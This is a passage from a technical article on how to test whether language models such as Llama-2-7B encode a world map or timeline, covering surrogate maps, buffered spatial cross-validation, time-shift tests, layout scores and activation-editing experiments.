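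Burt and colleagues applied this test to a correlation of −0.43 between the main pattern of gene activity in the brain and distance from the primary visual area. The *p*-value was about 2 in a billion with the standard test but 0.25 with surrogate maps, so smoothness alone could explain the correlation. Real effects can still pass this stricter test. A difference between sensory and other brain networks in a measure related to myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, remained significant at 0.01.

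The method assumes that values are normally distributed and that the map varies in the same way everywhere. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* relaxed the first assumption by resampling the surrogates' values from the real map, which preserves its distribution.

Another option is the spin test, which projects the real map onto a sphere and rotates it by a random angle. This preserves the map's pattern, but Burt and colleagues note that it leaves part of the brain's surface without values and doesn't work for structures below the surface. In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) make surrogate maps by rotating basic patterns derived from the brain's geometry.

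Researchers can also generate a random field from scratch. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* adds up 1,000 waves with random directions and wavelengths:

$$u(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ Z_{1,i} \cos(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) + Z_{2,i} \sin(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) \right]$$

Here **x** is a location in three dimensions, *N* is the number of waves, the two *Z* values are random normal numbers and σ² is the variance of the field. The random vectors **k** determine how quickly the field varies, so researchers can choose the distance over which values remain similar.

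### Shifted time series

Signals that drift over time cause the same problem. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, and an unrelated behavioural variable that either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or also drifted slowly. Harris used linear regression to predict the variable from the neurons and counted how often each method found a relationship that didn't exist.

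| Method | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Ten random folds | 100% | 100% |
| Ten blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later blocks from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The cross-validation figures overstate the problem, partly because Harris counted any improvement over guessing the training mean as a positive result, and partly because each block was only 20 trials long, much shorter than the drifts. Even so, block cross-validation can fail when a signal and a target both drift over most of the dataset, because a chance relationship in the training blocks can easily continue into the held-out one.

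The linear shift method takes the middle part of the behavioural record and tries to predict it from the neural data recorded at the same time. It then slides the neural data forwards and backwards by up to *N* trials. Let *m* be the number of positions, including the original one, where the prediction is at least as good as in the original position. The test finds a relationship at significance level α if

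$$m \leq \alpha (N + 1)$$

With *N* = 19 and a 5% level, the original position has to give better predictions than all 38 shifted ones. The method detected genuine relationships in 100% of the simulations with the switching variable and 89% of those with the drifting one. It requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on when the recording started. Harris also tried moving the end of the series to the beginning to avoid losing data. This creates a sudden jump that the original data don't have, so the shifted data predict worse and false positives increase.

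The shift method doesn't work for a timeline probe if the target is the year itself. Adding 100 to every year changes only the probe's intercept, so the shifted target is exactly as easy to predict as the original. The method works better for targets that rise and fall over time.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) shows how much such errors can matter. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of the actions an animal can choose. The standard method identified 42% of simulated neurons that encoded these values, but also 42% of simulated neurons whose activity drifted at random, when about 10% would be expected by chance. In real recordings from unrelated experiments, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats appeared to represent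 values from a simulated task. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not help.

To correct for this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. In one set of recordings, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also misses more genuine value neurons, since it detected only 29% of the simulated ones. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* argues that such neurons exist, but agrees that slow changes in both neural activity and action values make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

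### Testing a latitude probe on artificial maps

Researchers could use surrogate maps to test a latitude probe, but they can't simply match the semivariogram of latitude. Let *z* again be a place's height above the plane of the equator on a globe with radius 1. Averaged over the whole globe, the product of the heights of two places separated by an angle θ is

$$\overline{z_i z_j} = \frac{\cos\theta}{3}$$

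A normally distributed random map with exactly this autocorrelation always has the form

$$h(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is a place's position and **a** is a random vector. This is height along a different axis, or latitude measured from a different pole. Rotating the real map gives the same result. But a model with a perfect globe would have no trouble with a tilted latitude, so a high score on one can't count against the model. Tilted latitudes are more useful as a positive check, because a probe on a linear globe should predict them in unseen regions too.

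A useful artificial map has to be smooth locally without following one direction across the whole globe. Random fields with a limited range meet this requirement:

1. Convert each place's latitude and longitude into a position in three dimensions.
2. Choose a range, such as 1,000 km, and generate 1,000 random fields.
3. Replace the values of each field with the real latitudes in the same rank order, so that every artificial map has the same set of values as the real one.
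4. Train a probe on each artificial map with the same activations, split and method of choosing λ as for latitude.
5. Count the artificial maps, *b*, on which the probe scores at least as high as it does on latitude. The *p*-value is (1 + *b*)/1,001.
6. Repeat the test with longer ranges, and again with whole regions held out and a buffer around them at least as wide as the range.

This takes little extra computing because the matrix that ridge regression inverts depends only on the activations and λ. Researchers can reuse the same inverse for all 1,000 targets.

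The table gives the scores one would expect from three simple kinds of activation if the range is much smaller than a continent.

| What the activations contain | Artificial maps, random split | Latitude, random split | Artificial maps, region held out | Latitude, region held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar values for nearby places, no common directions | High | High | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
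| A separate feature for each country | Equal to the share of variance between countries | 0.96 | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| Only a linear globe | Low | High | Low | High |

Real activations may contain all three, so high scores on artificial maps under a random split would not rule out a globe. They would show only that the probe could have reached its score on latitude without one. A low score is also hard to interpret if the range is short, because a rough map is harder to predict than a smooth one. As the range grows, the random fields become more like tilted latitudes. Researchers should therefore report scores for several ranges instead of a single *p*-value.

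When regions are held out, a probe's scores on the artificial maps show how well it can do by luck. This matters because there are only a few continents, and a smooth pattern on four of them may happen to continue on the fifth.

The design already exists in neuroscience. *Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* uses several maps of brain organisation to predict how much glucose each region consumes, then repeats the prediction for 1,000 surrogate glucose maps. The prediction was better for the real map than for 99.4% of the surrogates. Ecologists did the reverse when they used paintings as artificial predictors of a real target.

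No language-model study seems to have run such a test on a latitude probe, although one may exist under another name. Zhang's team used a similar test, block permutation, for solar farms, but applied it to embeddings of satellite images.

Harris considers a test most reliable when the experimenter generates the target at random and can therefore draw new targets from the same process. Researchers can't do this with the Earth, but they could train a small language model on text about invented places, then compare how well a probe predicts the map the text describes with how well it predicts other maps from the same generator.

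## A test procedure for claims about maps and timelines in models

Suppose researchers have Llama-2-7B's activations for Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and want to know whether the model has a map of the world. Random splits, held-out regions, simple baselines and artificial maps each rule out some explanations of a good probe score but leave others open, so a full test combines all four.

### Stating the claim

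The right train-test split depends on the claim, so researchers should decide on the claim, the baselines and the result that would count against the claim before they see any scores.

| Claim | Split | Baselines | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position is decodable | Random split of the names of interest | Spelling, static embeddings | The activations predict position no better than the baselines |
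| The activations order places within countries | Some countries for training and others for testing, with country means removed | Static embeddings, artificial maps | The order in unseen countries is no better than chance |
| Places have shared coordinates | Buffers of growing radius, and whole regions held out | Country labels, static embeddings, artificial maps | The error rises to that of a guess once the country and its neighbours are gone |
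| Dates lie on one timeline | Gaps several times wider than the probe's usual error, and both ends of the period | Century labels, static embeddings | Predictions pile up at the edges of the gap |
| The model uses the coordinates | None, because researchers have to edit the activations | Random edits of the same size | Answers stay the same, or unrelated answers change as much |

If a linear probe fails the test for shared coordinates or a timeline, the result counts only against a linear version of the claim, because the model could still contain a curved map.

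### Measuring how far similarity extends

A semivariogram of the activations shows how far a training place can be from a test place and still help the probe predict its location. Researchers can replace the squared difference between two values in the usual formula with the squared distance between two activation vectors. The dataset has about 780 million pairs of places, but a random sample is enough. The curve will probably rise only slightly. Barenholtz found that country labels account for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations, so two places in the same country should still be 75–80% as different, on this measure, as two random places.

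The coordinates themselves have no useful range, because half the squared distance between two points keeps rising until they are on opposite sides of the Earth. On a globe with radius 1, it equals 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the points.

Researchers also need the range of the probe's errors. If the probe puts all of Peru too far east, a hundred Peruvian places are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. The errors have to come from places whose neighbours were not in the training data, because otherwise they can look independent, as they did in the study of central African forests. Researchers therefore first set the block size from the range of the activations, then measure the range of the errors on those blocks, and enlarge the blocks if the errors have the longer range.

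### Choosing the blocks

The main alternative to the map explanation is that the model encodes only which country each place is in, so no block should divide a country. Researchers can keep large countries whole and merge small neighbouring ones until each block is wider than the autocorrelation range. For the world dataset, this might give about 50 blocks.

The blocks also need a gap around them, so researchers should leave a buffer around each test place. *CartoVec* (2026), which evaluates location vectors made from open map data, holds out whole tiles of census areas and notes that this leaves no geographic gap between training and test units. But distance alone can't remove every link. Mexico and Spain are far apart but share a language, so researchers should repeat the test after removing from the training data all countries that share the test country's main language.

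Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their data contains many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe could therefore use the fact that a place is a station as evidence that it is British. Limiting the number of places of each type in a block would weaken this shortcut.

### Tuning inside the training blocks

*CartoVec* divides the tiles outside the test fold between training and validation. It uses the validation tiles to choose the probe's architecture and decide when to stop training, and the test tiles only for the final score. For a ridge probe, researchers should likewise use the validation tiles to choose the penalty λ and the layer.

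Barenholtz fixed layer 19 of Llama-2-7B in advance for the holdouts, but that layer may not have the best map. Validation within the training data selected layer 24 for the released split. Researchers can safely use the training blocks to choose the layer if they tune with the same buffer radius they use for testing. A smaller radius would favour settings that work well only when neighbours are available.

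### The buffered test

Distances should follow the surface of the Earth, which avoids the jump in longitude at 180 degrees. For latitudes φ, longitudes λ and an Earth radius *R* of 6,371 km, the distance is

$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{2}}$$

Chen and colleagues trained probes to minimise this distance directly. An alternative that keeps ridge regression is to predict each place's position in three dimensions and measure the error along the surface:

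```
inputs: a[layer][i]  activation of place i
        u[i]         position of place i on a globe of radius 1
        block[i]     block that contains place i
radii = [0, 100, 300, 1000, 2000, 4000]           # km

function buffered_error(i, pool, r, layer, lam):
    train = places j in pool with j != i and distance(i, j) > r
    probe = ridge(a[layer][train], u[train], lam)
    p     = probe(a[layer][i])
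    return 6371 * angle_in_radians(p, u[i])

for each block b:
    outside = all places not in b
    tune    = random sample of outside
    test    = random sample of places in b
    for each r in radii:
        (layer, lam) = setting with the lowest mean of
                       buffered_error(i, outside, r, layer, lam)
                       over i in tune
        error[b][r]  = mean of
                       buffered_error(i, all places, r, layer, lam)
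                       over i in test

for each r in radii:
    plot r against the mean of error[b][r] over all blocks
```

With 20 test places in each of 50 blocks, the final scores require 6,000 probes, and tuning requires more. Ridge regression makes this manageable because researchers can compute the matrix *A*ᵀ*A* once per layer, then subtract the contribution of the places inside each buffer.

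Two further runs help interpret the results. A 4,000 km buffer around Paris removes nearly all European places, which make up about 29% of those in Barenholtz's holdout test, so part of any rise in error may come from having less training data. The first run measures that part by removing the same number of places at random. The second run removes the test place's whole country as well as everything within the radius. Otherwise, a 1,000 km buffer around a town in Kansas leaves both coasts of the United States in the training data, and the probe can still use a country label to estimate the town's location.

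### Expected curves for three imaginary models

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the plot could reveal. Suppose every country is a disc 600 km across and belongs to a region 3,000 km across, with places spread evenly over both. One model's activations contain only country labels, and a second model's contain both country and region labels. A third model's activations contain no labels but place everything in one coordinate system, with an average error of 700 km.

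For the models with labels, the probe predicts the average position of the remaining training places in the test place's country. If none remain, it uses the region's label, if there is one. Otherwise it guesses the average position of all places, which we assume is 6,000 km off.

| Buffer radius | Country labels only | Country and region labels | Shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 200 km | 200 km | 700 km |
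| 300 km | 340 km | 340 km | 700 km |
| 1,000 km | 6,000 km | 1,300 km | 700 km |
| 4,000 km | 6,000 km | 6,000 km | 700 km |

With no buffer, the only model with a map has the largest error, so a random split would rank the models in the wrong order. The curves separate only once the buffer is larger than a country, and regional labels can look like a rough map until the buffer is larger than a region.

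Chu and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they trained language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Models given coordinates as text were best overall at reproducing descriptions of training locations, but models given a continuous encoding of the location did better in areas left out of training.

Real countries differ in size, so real curves would change gradually where these jump. Llama-2-7B may also have both country labels and a map. Its error would then start low, rise as the labels stopped helping and level off at a value that reflects the map's accuracy. That value may overstate the map's error, because the probe can still put weight on the labels of the remaining countries instead of the map.

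A test that no model can pass would also be useless, so researchers need to try the test on a model known to have a map, which could be a small one trained on an artificial world. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a world of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones in an Atlantic region called Atlantis. The pretraining data leaves out Atlantis entirely. This is stricter than leaving a region out of only the probe's training data, because a language model's own training data usually covers that region.

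### Baselines and uncertainty

Tests using spelling, static embeddings, country labels and artificial maps all need the same blocks, buffers and tuning as tests using the activations. Garg advises against expressing the results as a share of the range between the floor and ceiling when the estimated floor is well below zero, which is likely for R² when whole regions are missing from the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting all the error curves in kilometres on one graph.

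To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should draw whole blocks at random with replacement, recompute the difference in score between the activations and a baseline, and repeat this a few thousand times. Barenholtz did this using countries as the blocks. On 5,984 test places, the R² of static entity vectors was 0.11 lower than Llama-2-7B's, but the 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 0.24, so the size of the difference was quite uncertain even with that many places.

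Five continents are too few for this comparison, because even if a model beat a baseline on all five, a two-sided sign test would give a *p*-value of 0.0625. Fifty smaller blocks with wide buffers allow a much more precise comparison, although neighbouring blocks with similar errors still provide less information than independent ones.

### Scoring layout apart from position

A linear probe can fail in a held-out region because it has to extrapolate, even if the model arranges the places there correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that their probes had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. If so, a small correction should fix the predictions in a new region.

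Researchers can test this by training the probe on the other regions and then revealing the true positions of a few places in the held-out one, say ten. These anchors give an estimate of the region's true centre and of the centre of the probe's predictions. The distance between the two centres is the error in absolute position. For the remaining places, let *q* be the true offset from the true centre, in kilometres east and north, and *p* the predicted offset from the predicted centre. The layout score is

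$$L = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|q_i - p_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|q_i\|^2}$$

A probe that gets the layout of a region exactly right scores 1, even if it puts the whole region far from its true location. A probe that identifies only the country predicts the same point for every place in it and scores 0.

Shifting the predictions in this way does not change their direction or scale. More flexible corrections can fix more errors, but more of the resulting map then comes from the correction rather than from the predictions.

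| Correction | Numbers fitted | What the anchors supply | What the test still shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | The region's position | Directions and distances carry over from other regions |
| Shift and scale | 3 | Also the region's size | Directions carry over |
| Shift, scale and rotation | 4 | Also which way is north | The layout has the right shape |
| Any linear map plus a shift | 6 | Also the angles and proportions | Two features vary smoothly in different directions |

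A test that allows rotation would pass a model even if its direction for "north" in Europe were its direction for "west" in Africa. Passing would then show that the model has a map of each continent, but not that the maps share coordinates.

The six-number correction is an even weaker test. Over a small area, almost any smooth feature looks like a straight slope. If one predicted coordinate followed rainfall, which increased towards the north, and the other followed altitude, which increased towards the east, the correction could turn them into an accurate map. Shifting alone could not do this, so the shift-only correction should be the main test, with the other corrections reported beside it.

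The shift also reveals each region's average position, so researchers should not pool the corrected predictions into a single worldwide R². Country averages alone explain 96% of the variance in latitude, so a probe with a layout score of 0 in every country would still look excellent by that measure.

Two comparisons can show whether the anchors account for the score. Researchers can give the anchors to a baseline that assigns each test place the position of the anchor with the most similar activation. They can also apply the same correction to probes trained on artificial maps. Test places close to an anchor should not count towards the score, because spatial autocorrelation would inflate it again.

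For a timeline, the equivalent correction adds the same number of years to every prediction in a held-out period. Researchers should not let the correction reverse the order of the predictions, because a probe that ordered events backwards would then pass the test.

### Why no split shows use

Two language models could be identical up to layer 19 but differ in whether their later layers use the directions that encode latitude and longitude. Their activations at layer 19 would be the same, so a probe there would score the same on both models under every split, and only the models' answers could differ.

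In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) probed three models from the Llama and Qwen families on abstract spatial puzzles, such as finding the final position after a series of moves. In English, the probes predicted that position about equally well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (R² = 0.39) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (R² = 0.40), but Llama answered 2% of these puzzles correctly and Qwen 62%. The questions were multiple choice, so a score as low as 2% suggests that Llama often failed to answer in the required format. Even so, the probe scores did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

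Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found information that could be decoded from a language model but that the model did not use. They edited vectors extracted from language models towards chosen values of verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the models' choice of structure shifted accordingly. The same vectors also encoded an error signal that could in principle drive learning from examples, but the models did not use it when producing sentences.

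### Changing neurons and decoded coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark changed single neurons in Llama-2-7B to test whether the model uses the information that probes decode. Changing one neuron shifted the predicted decade of a song, film or book. That neuron had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, and they compared its effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer.

They also zeroed two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where each change hurt prediction most. For one space neuron, these passages were mostly about climate. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. Zeroing the other space neuron often made the model worse at predicting "Europe", for example in a sentence about Mount Etna.

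These neurons affect what the model writes about places. But lists of the ten worst cases don't show how large the effect is on average, and a neuron that helps predict "Europe" may indicate which continent a place is in rather than its coordinates.

Chen and colleagues worked with two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, and changed a city's activation in small steps so that a probe's prediction moved closer to the city's true location. A separate classifier, trained to name the country from the last layer, then became more accurate. Moving the prediction away from the true location made the classifier less accurate, and adding random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's predicted location towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for South American countries and fell for Asian ones, but not by enough to change its answer.

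They also edited GPT-Neo's activations at layer 12 and asked the model itself to complete a sentence about which country a city is in. Moving the coordinates closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving them away lowered it by about 0.50, to nearly zero. The large fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit can grow until it damages the activation in general. With a linear probe and squared error, each step away from the truth increases the error, which makes the next step larger. The paper reports no comparison with random edits of the same size for this test.

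The Tokyo result doesn't require shared coordinates either. Suppose the model has a separate feature *u* for each country, and a linear probe has learned latitude and longitude by weighting these features. Editing an activation *h* along the probe's two directions changes the feature for country *c* to

$$u_c \cdot (h + \alpha w_{\text{lat}} + \beta w_{\text{lon}}) = u_c \cdot h + \alpha\,\text{lat}_c + \beta\,\text{lon}_c$$

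Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires makes both α and β negative, which favours countries far to the south and west. South American countries would gain and Asian ones would lose even if the model stored countries as an unordered list.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, distinguishes whether later processing responds to the internal structure at all from whether the model succeeds because that structure matches the world. Such experiments can mix up these two questions. Chen's team addressed the second by making the coordinates more accurate, but the model's own answers improved very little. Williams adds that the structure may match patterns in how people use words, which themselves reflect the world.

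### Later interventions

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited Llama 2's activations along directions that predicted the model's answers about a person or place. They used a rank correlation over 100 held-out names to measure how consistently stronger edits produced larger numbers in the answers. For the 13B model, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude. The edits also affected other properties. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others. Some side effects make sense, because a person born later should also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may partly use a general direction for small and large numbers, which would not be a map or a timeline.

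*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* tested the positions of objects in short descriptions. Adding a direction such as "above" to the activations of a small Llama-3.2 model made it give the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% for "behind". The direction was added at the last token before the answer, so it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing an object's position in any internal scene.

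Newer studies have not settled the question for places. An and colleagues report that spatial information in the middle layers can influence answers, but is short-lived and differs between types of puzzle. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about 249 British towns and replaced activations from phrases such as "two hundred miles from" with those from "near". The effect was strongest at the number in the early layers and generally larger for long distances. This preliminary experiment tests how the model processes distance words, not whether it uses the towns' coordinates.

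In a stronger experiment, researchers would learn the direction for "north" without any European places, then use it to shift the model's representation of a European town 500 km north. If the model used shared coordinates, its answers about the nearest large city, the distance to Rome and the length of a midsummer day should change to fit the new location, while its answers about the town's population should not. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the language a model writes in, offers a suitable control in the form of random directions scaled to the same length as the real edit. Researchers should also use the direction for an artificial map as a control, because it would come from the same kind of probe and the same activations but correspond to nothing in the world.
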